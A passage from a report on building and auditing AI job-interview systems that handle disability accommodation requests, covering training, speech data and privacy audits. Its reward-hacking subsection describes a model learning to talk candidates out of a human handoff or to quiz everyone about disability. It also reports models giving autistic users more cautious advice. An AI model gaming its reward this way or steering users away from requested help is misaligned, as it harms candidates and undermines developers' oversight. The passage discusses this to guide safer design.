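| Permission to use a screen reader | Confirm that the candidate may use it | It doesn't work with the test |
| Camera off | Turn it off if nobody scores the video | The employer needs it to check identity |
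| A human interviewer | Stop and offer the available times | No suitable time is available |
| Questions in advance | Pass on the request | Always |
| A captioner or interpreter | Pass on the request | Always |
| A different test | Stop the test and pass on the request | Always |

The employer should approve the plainer versions of questions because a language model that rewords a question on the spot might give away part of the answer. A person should also decide whether to send questions in advance. Having them early helped the job seeker with dyslexia, but it also gives a candidate more time to prepare, so the employer should consider sending them to everyone.

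When a candidate can't complete the standard identity check, a person should verify their identity. One candidate in Shock and Silverman's report had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face. The candidate couldn't hold a phone or turn their head to the right, so a caregiver had to help. A recruiter could have checked the candidate's identity on a short video call.

Maya could continue her interview because written questions met her immediate need, but a candidate who needs a sign language interpreter has to wait for one. The system should save her place without asking whether she wants to try without one. The employer should also keep the job open until she has had her interview, or the handoff will be of little use to her.

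Handoffs can fail because nobody answers them. Heckman (2026), in *Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees*, reports that staff at the US Labor Department described waiting months or longer for decisions. The department is considering AI that would sort requests and flag missing documentation. This could help if staff are losing time on paperwork, but if too few people have the authority to decide, requests will only reach the same queue sooner. An employer using AI interviews should set a deadline for decisions, perhaps one working day, and name a backup for when the person who decides is away.

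### Ambiguous remarks

When a candidate says "I need a minute", she may be thinking, taking medication, waiting for pain to pass or answering the door. The system can stop the clock without asking why, say "Take the time you need, and press Continue when you're ready", and then stay quiet.

An employer worried that candidates will use the pause to look up an answer could give everyone the same allowance, such as two pauses of up to five minutes, and let the system grant a longer pause on request. Most interview questions are about a candidate's own experience, so there is little to look up.

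Sometimes one response covers every likely meaning. "Sorry, I can't hear you" may come from someone with a broken speaker or someone with hearing loss, and text on the screen helps both. "This isn't working for me" could refer to the sound, the avatar or the time limit, so the system should ask "What would make it easier to continue?" and give examples, such as typing or talking to a person. Without examples, a nervous candidate may not know what she is allowed to ask for. If she says "never mind", the system should tell her she can still ask later, then continue the interview.

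A question like "Could we do the rest on Thursday?" may be an accommodation request even if the candidate doesn't mention a disability, as it was for the applicant with ADHD. The system should save the interview and pass the question to a person, as it would if the candidate had mentioned one. Recruiters shouldn't treat the question as a sign that the candidate lacks interest.

The opposite mistake is to treat any mention of a disability as a request. A candidate for a teaching job might say, "I'm dyslexic, so I've learned to explain things in several ways." This is part of a good answer. Many of the job seekers who spoke to Kameswaran and colleagues deliberately presented their disability as a strength in interviews. If the system interrupted to ask whether she needed help with reading, it would turn an answer about teaching into a conversation about her dyslexia. It should let her finish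 and then continue the interview as usual.

### Inferring needs or offering options to everyone

Some candidates need an accommodation but never ask for one. Shock and Silverman cite earlier research in which disabled people held back because they feared the employer would refuse or react badly. Asking also takes effort. Taheri and colleagues point out that assistants leave users to volunteer every need, which burdens people who type slowly or whose speech is interrupted by voice systems. Software that noticed and responded to a problem would spare them this effort.

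Good human interviewers do something similar. One of Kameswaran and colleagues' participants, who walks with a limp, liked it when interviewers mentioned that they could take either the stairs or the elevator. The interviewers had presumably noticed her limp but offered the choice without commenting on it. Someone who defends inference could fairly ask why software shouldn't do the same.

The same group of job seekers strongly disliked the idea of software that detects disability. They wanted to decide when to disclose a disability and to whom. They also expected the software to make mistakes, because people with the same condition differ, and some pointed out that it could wrongly label non-disabled people as disabled. A human interviewer who notices a limp usually keeps no record of it, but software may store the result and pass it on to people the candidate has never met.

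As a compromise, Taheri and colleagues suggest that an assistant show users anything it has inferred about them and let them correct or delete it. This makes sense for a personal assistant that someone uses every day. In a job interview, the employer would already have guessed at the candidate's health by the time the candidate saw the inference. Few candidates would feel comfortable correcting it, and some might confirm a disability they had meant to keep private.

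An interviewer that offers options to everyone doesn't have to guess who needs them. A notice that all candidates may use assistive software would have reached the blind candidate who closed their screen reader, without the system having to detect it. But options also have drawbacks. In a second study, Sakib and colleagues tested features for recorded interviews. Being able to edit an answer gave people a greater sense of control and competence. Being able to re-record was useful but sometimes frustrating, and people who had both options found it harder to decide what to do. A first screen with 15 settings could itself be a barrier, especially for someone with a cognitive disability.

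A short list plus one open question would probably work better. ERE suggests starting interviews by asking candidates what would help them have their best experience. Kameswaran and colleagues' participants appreciated interviewers who asked about their needs before they mentioned a disability. But nobody in Taheri's study suggested, unprompted, that an assistant should ask about disability, and one participant was uncomfortable with profiling questions. These findings are compatible because a question about the interview doesn't require candidates to describe themselves.

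An AI interviewer should offer every candidate on-screen text, longer pauses and typed answers at the start, and ask what else would help. During the interview, it can respond to events without classifying the person. For example, if it has interrupted someone twice, it can offer a longer pause, as it would for anyone else. It has no reason to work out why the interruptions happened or record a guess. Some candidates will still say nothing and do worse than they should have, but a clear notice at each stage can reduce this problem.

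### Asking for proof

The case for demanding proof is that people may claim a disability to gain an advantage. The Fox News article *Experts rip college students as reports expose them for abusing system* (Miller, 2026) cites The Atlantic's figures that more than 20% of undergraduates at Brown and Harvard, and 34% at Amherst, had registered as disabled. Critics say some students obtain dubious diagnoses of conditions such as ADHD and anxiety to get extra time or better housing. Sarah Parshall Perry of the campaign group Defending Education, who says she has a disability, argues that this harms students with real disabilities.

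Employers have some reason to share the concern, because candidates compete for jobs and one candidate's unfair advantage can keep another from getting the job. Sakib and colleagues found Reddit users who described getting around AI interviews by having chatbots write their answers. If applicants knew that an AI interviewer gave double time to anyone who asked, some would probably ask without needing it.

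The university figures don't show how many accommodation claims were false. Stanford told Fox News that its widely reported figure of 38%, for 2023, counted everyone who had registered with its accessibility office. In fall 2025, 12.5% of its undergraduates received academic accommodations. Registrations could also rise because doctors diagnose more people or students feel less ashamed to come forward. One Stanford student wrote in The Sunday Times about an acquaintance who had faked a disability, but a single case can't show how common this is.

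Requiring proof would also do little about the critics' main complaint, that students have obtained diagnoses they shouldn't have, because a student with a dubious diagnosis can still produce a document. The requirement would do more to stop people who can't afford an assessment or can't get an appointment in time. Even with a genuine letter confirming Maya's hearing loss, the employer would not know whether she wanted text, a captioner or a different avatar.

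Suppose 50 candidates ask for extra time on a test, and 45 of them need it. The employer requires a doctor's letter within a week, and nine of the 45 can't get one in time. Of the five who don't need extra time, three give up and two produce a letter. The rule stops three people from gaining an unfair advantage but denies nine a fair chance. It could do more good than harm if there were more false requests or a longer deadline, so an employer that wants proof should first estimate how many genuine requests requiring it would block.

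Whether to ask for documentation depends largely on whether the change would help someone who doesn't need it. Written questions give a hearing candidate little advantage, and an employer worried about even that can show them to everyone. Extra time on a reasoning test, however, can also help people who don't need it. If the job doesn't require speed, relaxing the limit for everyone removes the incentive to lie. If the job does require speed, the case for documentation is stronger. It is stronger still for licensing bodies, because their exams protect the public and candidates usually have months to prepare the paperwork.

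An AI interviewer should therefore never ask for proof itself. It should grant the simple changes on request, as it did for Maya. When a change could give an unfair advantage, a person should decide whether documentation is necessary and ask only for documents relevant to that change. The candidate should send them directly to that person, so that no medical letter ends up in the interview file.

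## Training an AI interviewer to handle requests

To answer Maya well, an AI interviewer has to notice an indirect request, stop the timer, turn on the text and be honest about what it can't arrange. Ordinary software can guarantee some of this. The rest depends on how the language model behaves, which developers can shape with instructions and training.

There may be no published method for training AI interviewers specifically to handle accommodation requests. This section proposes combining standard training methods with research on related problems, such as how models change their advice when a user says they are autistic.

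### What to fix in software

Suppose handling a request takes four steps: recognizing it, stopping the timers, sending it to the right person and storing it where the scorer can't read it. If a language model does all four and gets each right 98% of the time, it handles about 92% of requests correctly, assuming the errors are independent. If software reliably does the last three, the figure rises to 98%. Developers should leave the model only the work that requires judgment about language:

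| Part of the response | What the software does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a request | Shows an "Ask for a change" button throughout | Recognizes requests in the candidate's own words |
| Timers | Stops them all when the candidate or the model signals a request | Nothing |
| Permissions | Holds the list of changes the employer has approved | Matches the candidate's words to the list, and asks if unsure |
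| Human handoff | Sends the message and reports whether it arrived | Explains who will reply and what is still undecided |
| Storage | Saves the request away from the interview answers | Marks where the request begins and ends |

The button lets candidates make a request even if the model misses what they say. The software should also display its own status line, such as "Written questions: on". If the model's reply wrongly states that written questions are on, the candidate can see the mistake and press the button.

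### A written rule

Training starts with a written description, which would set out the procedure for answering requests, hard cases, and the reasons for each instruction. The reasons help because no list of cases is complete. A model told only not to ask for a diagnosis might still ask, "How long have you had trouble hearing?" If the model were also told that candidates may feel unable to refuse questions about their health, it would have a reason to avoid that question too.

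Companies that build general-purpose models publish similar documents for all uses of their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behavior. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Honesty rules out telling Maya that a captioner is booked when nobody has booked one. Faithfulness to intent is harder to apply, because the employer may have told the model to stick to the interview questions while the candidate is asking for an accommodation.

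Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses this conflict more directly. A business can restrict what Claude helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. A candidate would then at least learn that she has to contact the employer. These principles are a useful minimum, but the employer still has to specify which changes the system can make and who handles requests for other changes.

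Many companies that sell AI interviewers build them on another company's model. They should first try putting the written rule in the model's instructions, because a strong model may need nothing more. Further training is worth the expense only if the model keeps making mistakes.

### Example dialogues

The next step is to train the model on examples of good replies. Developers could ask a language model to write thousands of them, but the examples would probably cover some disabilities much better than others.

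Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, asked 17 models 35 general questions about accessibility, such as how workplaces can become more welcoming to disabled people. They counted how many of nine categories of disability each answer addressed. The average share of categories addressed ranged from 44% for a small Qwen model to 64% for GPT-4.1. Every model addressed vision in at least 74% of its answers, but none addressed speech in more than 34%. No model gave detailed advice on speech in more than one of its 35 answers.

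The researchers also gave four smaller models a prompt that listed all nine categories and asked for practical advice on each relevant one. Average coverage rose by only three to five percentage points. Newer models would probably follow such a prompt more closely.

This audit measured which categories the models mentioned, and a good answer to some questions might not need all nine. GPT-4.1 also drafted the questions and judged the answers, which could have raised its score, although a second model largely agreed with its judgments about coverage. The models' neglect of speech disabilities should still concern anyone building a voice interviewer, because people with these disabilities are among those such a system is most likely to fail.

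Developers can control which needs the training dialogues cover by setting the number for each. They could request 100 dialogues for each of ten needs, such as longer pauses, typed answers and a human interviewer, rather than 1,000 about disability in general. The candidates in each set should ask in different ways and at different points in the interview. Disabled people should write or correct a good share of the dialogues, because candidates invented by a language model may ask more directly than real ones do.

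The model also needs training dialogues in which it should just continue the interview. These would include the teaching candidate who learned to explain things in several ways because of her dyslexia, and someone who says "I couldn't hear myself think in that office" about a former job. If every mention of hearing in the examples led to an offer of captions, the model would learn to interrupt good answers.

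### Comparisons judged by disabled people

Examples teach a model what a good reply looks like, but often several replies are acceptable and some are better than others. Developers can show two replies to the same remark and ask people which they prefer. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts those choices. A common formula is:

probability that a judge prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

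If 75 of 100 judges prefer reply A to reply B, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. If they split evenly, the scores should be equal.

Disabled people should do most of the judging, since they are more likely to know how it would feel to receive a reply. They will also disagree with one another, as research on autism shows. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks or go home and rest. They ran 120 versions of each of 12 dilemmas, each version ten times with a statement that the user was autistic and ten times without. They collected 345,000 responses, including those from checks on the method.

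Telling the models that the user was autistic often changed their advice, usually toward caution. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned being autistic and 15.5% of the time when the user did not. On average, the six models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining when autism was mentioned. Most also became more likely to advise against going on a date or trying something new.

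All six models are now old, and the researchers forced them to choose between two options, which probably made the differences larger than they would be in ordinary conversation. The pattern still matters for interviews. If a candidate says "I'm autistic, and I find these hypothetical questions hard", a cautious model might offer to skip them. She could lose the marks for those questions if she accepts, even though the offer seems considerate. She may only have wanted the questions to be more specific.

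The researchers then showed some of the results to 11 autistic adults. When a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and another thought the advice made some sense. A third appreciated cautious advice in general because being pushed could lead to burnout. An average score would hide this kind of disagreement. If half the judges prefer "Would you like to skip this one?" to "What would make the question clearer?" and the other half find the offer to skip insulting, the two replies get the same score even though one offends many people. When judges split like this, developers should favor the reply that leaves the decision to the candidate.

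Wohn and colleagues also found that several participants assumed a model's advice was condescending when they saw only a chart of its choices, but judged it more kindly after reading its reasons. A judge could similarly prefer the warmer of two replies to Maya without noticing that the system behind it never turned on the text. Judges should therefore see the system's actions as well as its replies.

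The study recommends training models to treat a disclosure as context rather than a reason for caution. To train an interviewer this way, developers could write each request twice, once with a disclosure and once without, and reward the model for making the same change both times. Maya should get her questions in writing whether or not she mentions that she reads lips. The study also suggests that models ask follow-up questions, but warns that a long series would burden the user. During a job interview, one short question is usually enough.

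### Practice with simulated candidates

The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Another language model plays the candidate, following a card that the interviewer model can't see. Maya's card might describe someone who needs text, would like the avatar hidden, won't mention her hearing unless asked, and gives up after one refusal. Other cards describe candidates who need no change.

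One training item starts with Maya's original remark about lip-reading and the avatar. Here are two possible replies:

| | Reply | What the software recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "Yes. Everything I ask will now appear as text. Can you read the question on the screen? You have the full two minutes again, and I can hide the avatar if you like." | Text on, time restored |
| Bad | "All done! I really admire how you manage. Are you completely deaf?" | Text off |

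A rubric turns the difference into a score. The weights below are only a starting point:

| Rubric point | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The text is on before the interview continues | +4, or −4 if it is not | Software record |
| The reply checks that she can read it | +1 | Transcript |
| She gets the question again with full time | +1 | Software record |
| The reply asks about her hearing or diagnosis | −4 | Transcript |
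| The reply says something is done when it isn't | −4 | Both |
| The reply pities her or praises her for coping | −1 | Transcript |

The good reply scores 6, the bad one −13, and a flat refusal −4. The most important point can be scored objectively from the software record. Another language model can score the rest from the transcript, and people should review a sample of its scores.

The model might answer this request eight times in one round of training. If it switches on the text in five replies but not in the other three, training makes it more likely to do so in the future. Developers would repeat this with thousands of different cards so that the model doesn't just memorize how to answer someone who reads lips.

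### How a reward can go wrong

Reinforcement learning encourages any behavior that earns points, including behavior the developers didn't intend. Suppose 50 of 1,000 simulated candidates need an accommodation, and the model earns a point for each one it helps. One version waits for requests and helps 45. Another asks everyone "Do you have a disability?" and helps 48. Training would favor the second version, even though it asked all 1,000 candidates a question that interviewers in the US have to avoid.

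Deducting a tenth of a point for each such question would lower the second version's score by 100 points, putting it far below the first version's. The deduction should not apply when the model offers the same options to every candidate.

Rewarding the model with a point for each finished interview creates a different problem, because over many rounds of training it could become very good at talking candidates out of their requests. Suppose ten candidates ask to speak to a person instead. If the model transfers them all, none of them finishes the AI interview and it gets no points. If it says "Most people get used to me after a question or two. Shall we keep going?", perhaps six will continue, and it gets six points.

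Counting a successful handoff as a finished interview would remove that incentive, since handing over all ten would earn ten points. But the model might then hand over anyone whose interview was going slowly. The hidden cards help because a handoff can earn points only when the candidate wanted one. A candidate who says "never mind" after being pressed should count as a failure, even if she finishes the interview.

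Automatic detectors of ableist language can also mislead training. Phutane and colleagues have released a detector they developed after their audit of invented hiring discussions. They had a GPT-5 model label 2,655 of the conversations, then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on those labels. On 60 other conversations labeled by human experts, the detector's macro F1 score ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 depending on the type of harm. Macro F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

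The lowest score was for ability saviorism, which means offering help that nobody requested. This is the harm most easily confused with a good answer to an accommodation request. The detector was trained on discussions between imaginary hiring managers about an absent candidate, so it might flag "I've asked Tom to arrange a captioner" even though Maya had asked for one. A model penalized for every flag could learn to stop offering help. Developers would do better to use the detector to choose replies for people to review than to include it in the reward.

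### Speech data from people who stutter

A voice interviewer also has to recognize stuttered speech and wait through blocks, because better replies don't help a candidate whose words never reach the language model. Its developers need recordings of people who stutter to make this work.

Some existing data on stuttered speech is poor. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes LibriStutter, an influential English dataset whose makers added artificial stuttering sounds to recordings of fluent speakers. Labels can be unreliable too. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, report that annotators who stutter disagreed with the labels on more than 25% of the clips in a widely cited dataset. These annotators drew on cues such as breathing and speed, while people who don't stutter often relied on what they could plainly hear.

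Tang and colleagues also question the common practice of cutting out "silence" before training. This could remove silent blocks, and an end-of-turn detector trained on the remaining audio could not learn that a speaker who has gone quiet may still be mid-sentence.

StammerTalk, a community of Chinese speakers who stutter, gathered and prepared its own speech recordings in Mandarin, as Li and Wu describe in *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*. The dataset contains 50 hours of speech from 72 people, according to *Our Collective Voices*. In *AS-70*, Gong, Xue and colleagues (2024) found that further training on this data significantly improved how well two existing models, including OpenAI's Whisper, recognized stuttered speech.

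AImpower.org, a US nonprofit that worked with StammerTalk, has also involved people who stutter in decisions about collecting and labeling recordings. Its team chose unscripted conversations and voice commands over reading aloud because people who stutter commonly use speech technology in these situations. People who stutter, or their allies, conducted the conversations, which helped contributors feel comfortable. This matters because listening to and labeling one's own stutter can be distressing. Unscripted conversation is also closer to a job interview than the reading tasks in many older datasets.

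Contributors want a say in what happens to their recordings. For *Govern With, Not For* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues interviewed eight stuttering advocates and surveyed 149 people who stutter, 83 in China and 66 in the US. In both countries, respondents rated the importance of four protections at an average of 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 each: vetting the people who use the data, regular updates, a way to ask questions, and easy deletion. Some advocates also wanted separate choices, such as whether to share audio alone or video as well.

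The US respondents were much less willing to support commercial products (3.20) than academic research (4.36). The gap was smaller among Chinese respondents, who rated them 4.31 and 4.71. A company building an AI interviewer therefore can't assume that people who gave their voices to researchers would be happy to help it. One advocate adapted a release form from ChatGPT's text because the project was short of time, and realized only later that a technology company might want the recordings.

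A clearer license could prevent such surprises. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped three disability organizations write licenses for collections of 400 photographs each, with clauses on permitted uses and respectful representation. A similar license for speech recordings could let developers use them to train an interviewer to wait longer, but forbid using them to identify applicants who stutter. The organizations still worried about how they would monitor and enforce their terms, and AImpower is still working out how the community should oversee its data.

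A company that needs recordings in English may be able to work with an existing project, such as the Speech Accessibility Project (2026). In May 2026 it was recruiting US adults who stutter, with mentors from AImpower, and deaf and hard-of-hearing adults, with mentors from Gallaudet University. It could not enroll residents of Illinois, Texas or Washington, probably because those states have laws on biometric data such as voiceprints. Reusing past job interviews would be faster than collecting new recordings with consent, but those candidates spoke in order to get a job, and some may have mentioned their health.

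Whoever collects the recordings should explain the limits of deletion before anyone agrees to take part. A company can remove a recording from its files and leave it out of future training, but a model already trained on the recording does not change unless the company retrains it.

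## Testing without collecting candidates' health information

An AI interviewer trained to handle accommodation requests may still give disabled candidates unfair results. To measure this directly, an employer would have to know which candidates are disabled and compare their results with everyone else's. But US employers generally may not ask about disability before a job offer, except in voluntary questions that support affirmative action. Asking also creates a record that could reach a recruiter or a scorer, and candidates who fear this may not answer truthfully. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines a similar conflict in EU law between preventing discrimination and protecting personal data.

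Much of the testing can avoid this problem because it doesn't need real candidates. One possible audit has four stages:

| Stage | What the auditor wants to know | Whose information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Synthetic candidates | Does the interviewer recognize and answer requests? | Nobody's |
| 2. Paired tests | Does a request change the score? | Nobody's |
| 3. Planted details | Where does health information end up? | Nobody's |
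| 4. Real outcomes | How do disabled people actually fare? | Real candidates' and paid testers' |

The employer should fix the problems it finds at each stage before starting the next. Nobody appears to have published an audit that combines all four stages.

### Stage one: synthetic candidates

A synthetic candidate is an invented test persona or recording that contains no real person's health information. Each one has a card that describes a functional need and how the candidate would raise it, without giving a diagnosis. Eight of the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed reported more than one kind of disability, so some cards should combine needs, such as written questions and extra time to type.

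If the auditor tests ten needs, with six ways of asking for each and three points at which the candidate asks (before the first question, in the middle of an answer, or after the system has interrupted), that makes 180 interviews. Another 180 should feature candidates who need no change, including some who mention a disability as part of a good answer, to measure how often the system offers unwanted help. The auditor should write new cards for all 360 interviews, because a model may do well on the cards its developers used in training and badly on others.

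The auditor then compares each transcript with the software's records to check that the timers stopped, the text appeared, and the system arranged everything it promised. Handoffs to staff should go to the real inbox, and if a synthetic candidate asks for a captioner, a staff member should reply by the deadline. Staff should know that some requests will be tests, but not which ones, and the auditor should cancel any booking before it costs money.

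A perfect result on a small test can be misleading. If the system handles all 18 requests for one need correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 15%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. An auditor who wants to rule out a failure rate above 1% needs about 300 interviews without a failure, which is practical with synthetic candidates because they are cheap.

To test a voice interviewer, the auditor can insert silences of one, two, four and eight seconds mid-sentence in a recording of a fluent answer. This shows how long a pause can last before the system interrupts. It doesn't test how well speech recognition handles stuttered words, which requires recordings from people who stutter.

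The same approach works for exam software. The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends checking for false positives in disability-related scenarios before deployment. An actor could take a mock exam while leaning toward a magnifier, reading aloud and leaving for an approved break. The auditor could then count the flags the software raises.

A simulated disabled candidate can easily be a stereotype. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a test of AI memory that uses invented users, warns that profiles written by language models may reproduce stereotyped links between traits such as age, occupation, appearance and voice. A model playing a blind candidate might politely explain what a screen reader is and ask for exactly the right setting, while a real candidate might know only that the page has stopped responding and be too annoyed or tired to explain the problem well. Using the same model for both candidate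 and interviewer may also produce fewer misunderstandings than would occur between a person and a machine.

Disabled reviewers should rewrite or reject unrealistic cards for synthetic candidates, and a different model or a person should play the candidate. The auditor can later check the cards against the problems that real testers find. If testers report 12 problems and the synthetic candidates revealed only five of them, the auditor needs better cards.

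### Stage two: paired tests of the scorer

In a paired test, an auditor runs a system twice and changes one thing, much as Kamruzzaman and Kim varied only the answer to a disability question. To test a scorer, the auditor can take an invented interview and make a second copy in which the candidate also asks for the questions in writing. Both copies should get the same score because the candidate's answers are identical.

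Suppose the auditor does this with 400 invented candidates:

| | Passes with the request | Fails with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without the request | 200 | 30 |
| Fails without the request | 10 | 160 |

The 360 candidates who get the same result both times reveal nothing about the direction of any bias. The other 40 do. If the request made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, so about 20 should go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

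McNemar's statistic = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

The pass rate falls from 57.5% to 52.5%, a drop of five percentage points (95% confidence interval about two to eight points). If accommodation requests had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in only about two of every 1,000 audits (p ≈ 0.002).

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had compared 400 candidates who made a request with 400 different candidates who didn't, the same two pass rates would have given a p-value of about 0.16, and most researchers would have attributed the difference to chance. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, would also have missed the problem. Under that rule, a selection rate raises concern if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 52.5 to 57.5, or 91%.

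The auditor should also score each original interview twice, because language models can give different scores to the same text. If 20 results differ between the two runs, about ten in each direction, then some of the 40 changes in the paired test were probably random. This check also detects effects that cancel out. If a request helped 20 candidates and hurt 20 others, McNemar's statistic would be zero, but the 40 changes would still be twice the number from repeat scoring.

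Making a transcript longer might change its score, regardless of what is added. To check this, the auditor can make a third copy in which the candidate says something irrelevant of about the same length as the request, such as "Sorry, that was my doorbell. I'm ready to carry on now." If this remark lowers scores as much as the request does, the scorer is penalizing interruptions in general. That still hurts people who ask for help, but the employer would fix it differently.

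Testing several needs can produce false alarms. With ten needs and a 5% threshold for each, an unbiased scorer has a 40% chance of failing at least one test. The auditor should repeat any failed test with new interviews before concluding that the scorer is biased against people with that need.

These tests are worth running on both the scorer alone and the whole system. Giving the request directly to the scorer shows how much harm a leak could do. In the whole system, the software should remove the request before scoring, so any remaining differences should be random. If the scorer is biased when tested alone but the whole system isn't, the separation is working, and the employer has a strong reason to keep checking it.

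### Stage three: planted health details

A health detail can also spread through the system without affecting the score. To trace this spread, the auditor puts a different invented detail into each of, say, 200 interviews and then searches for those details everywhere the system stores or displays information.

An auditor who plants only remarks unrelated to the job, such as "My new migraine tablets are strong," may underestimate how often a system leaks health information. *PiSAs* (2026), a study of AI systems shared by several users, measured how often information reached someone who should not have seen it. The average rate was 15.1% for private details attached to useful evidence and 0.9% for personal details unrelated to the task. A better test attaches the health detail to useful evidence, as in "I reorganized the stockroom when my dialysis moved to mornings, and we cut picking errors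 by a third." The scorer should receive the improvement in the stockroom and nothing about dialysis.

| Where the auditor looks | What should be there |
|---|---|
| Accommodation record | The functional need, without the diagnosis |
| Scorer's input and comments | Neither |
| Recruiter's summary | Neither |
| Technical logs | Neither |
| Original recording | Both, with restricted access |
| A later interview for another job | Neither, unless the candidate chose to keep the need on file |

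Besides a search for the word "dialysis", the test needs a person or another model to check each summary's meaning, because a summary might mention "kidney treatment" or "regular medical appointments" instead. The auditor should also count vague leaks, since "may have health limitations" could harm the candidate as much as the name of a condition.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used planted details on a larger scale to test AI assistants that remember their users. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, about areas such as health, money and relationships. Each model received a person's details and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. A detail could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. The researchers counted a violation if a model revealed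 a detail even once in five attempts at any task where that detail was inappropriate. They also measured completeness, the share of necessary details that the model included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

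In one violation, a message to a university's financial aid office about a person's change in circumstances revealed that their blood pressure medication had been increased. The models often chose the right general subject but could not tell which of its details the recipient needed.

These percentages are worst cases, not the share of messages that contained a leak. After one task, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the details. This rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran every prompt five times. An auditor should therefore repeat each test. If a leak has a 5% chance of occurring in any one interview, 20 repetitions have a 64% chance of catching it, and 60 have a 95% chance.

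For accommodations, sharing what the recipient needs matters as much as protecting privacy. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to share the absolute minimum, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. An AI interviewer that did the same might keep a candidate's hearing loss private but fail to tell the next interviewer that she needs written questions. The auditor should count both leaks and omissions. A model can leak less without omitting much more, though. GPT-5 shared nearly as many necessary details as Qwen3 32B with about a third of the violations.

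The benchmark has limitations. GPT-5 labeled which details were appropriate for each task, and the researchers used only the labels on which three simulated attitudes to privacy agreed, leaving more than a third of the details in a typical task unlabeled. The models also wrote single messages, whereas an interview is a conversation. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to conversations between two AI agents and found that leakage rose as much as threefold between one turn and six. Average leakage was low, ranging from about 1% to 5% across models, but the study tested only small and medium-sized open models. An auditor should plant some details early and let the interview run to the end.

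The models tested in *CIMemories* are now old, but newer ones still vary widely in how often they leak information. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. Among those that completed more than 75% of their tasks, the leakage rate in tasks they didn't refuse ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An employer therefore can't assume that a capable model will keep information private. Reasoning before answering isn't a reliable safeguard either. It reduced violations in *CIMemories* but slightly increased them in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

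Training can help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a new training method cut a small Qwen model's violations on *CIMemories* from about 26% to below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it share sensitive details in the wrong context. Training an interviewer to respond warmly to requests could do the same, so the auditor should repeat the planted-detail tests after every update.

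Memory needs a separate test because systems can save information without being asked. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without a user's request, and 35% of the users had health information stored. One of the researchers, who is disabled, described an assistant adding a stored fact about her typing speed to unrelated emails. An auditor can ask the AI interviewer to delete a synthetic candidate's information, apply for another job as the same candidate, and check whether any of the information reappears.

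*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of deletion, retention and inappropriate disclosure in one benchmark set for memory systems. It found that a system could perform its tasks well and still protect privacy badly. Rules about what a system may recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but also made systems somewhat less helpful. An AI interviewer can accept that loss more easily than a personal assistant can, because it rarely needs to remember a candidate after the application ends.

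### Stage four: real outcomes

The employer eventually has to look at what happens to real candidates, because synthetic candidates never quit a website out of exhaustion and cannot show how many real people the system disadvantages.

Testing can start with data that doesn't include anyone's health information. The system can count how often it interrupts people, how many run out of time and how many leave at each screen. If 8% of candidates leave at the camera check and 1% leave at each of the other steps, the employer should examine the camera check, regardless of who those candidates are.

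Counting accommodation requests is useful for checking response times but a poor way to measure fairness. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 1,000 of them need a change to the assessment, and only 100 of those ask for one. The pass rate is 50% among those who ask and among the 9,000 who need no change, but only 30% among the 900 who need a change and don't ask. The employer sees a pass rate of 50% for people who made requests and 48% for everyone else. It would conclude that disabled candidates are doing fine, although 180 people failed who would have passed with the right format. Requests may also fall either because candidates are using better options or because they can no longer find the request button.

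Many employers already ask an optional demographic question. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, a review by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), reports that most of the recruitment tools it looked at put this question at the end of the process. Employers used the answers to monitor bias, not to make hiring decisions. Asking at the end may reassure candidates, but anyone who couldn't finish the assessment never reaches the question, so the results leave out the people the system failed most badly.

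### Learning the total without learning each answer

Randomized response lets candidates answer a sensitive question without fully revealing the truth. Before answering "Do you have a disability?", each candidate privately tosses two coins. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, the candidate gives the opposite of the true answer. Otherwise the candidate tells the truth. The employer never sees the coins, so it can't be sure what any one answer means. But it knows how the coins affect the total:

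share answering yes = 0.75 × disabled share + 0.25 × (1 − disabled share)

If 35% say yes, the estimated disabled share is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 20%.

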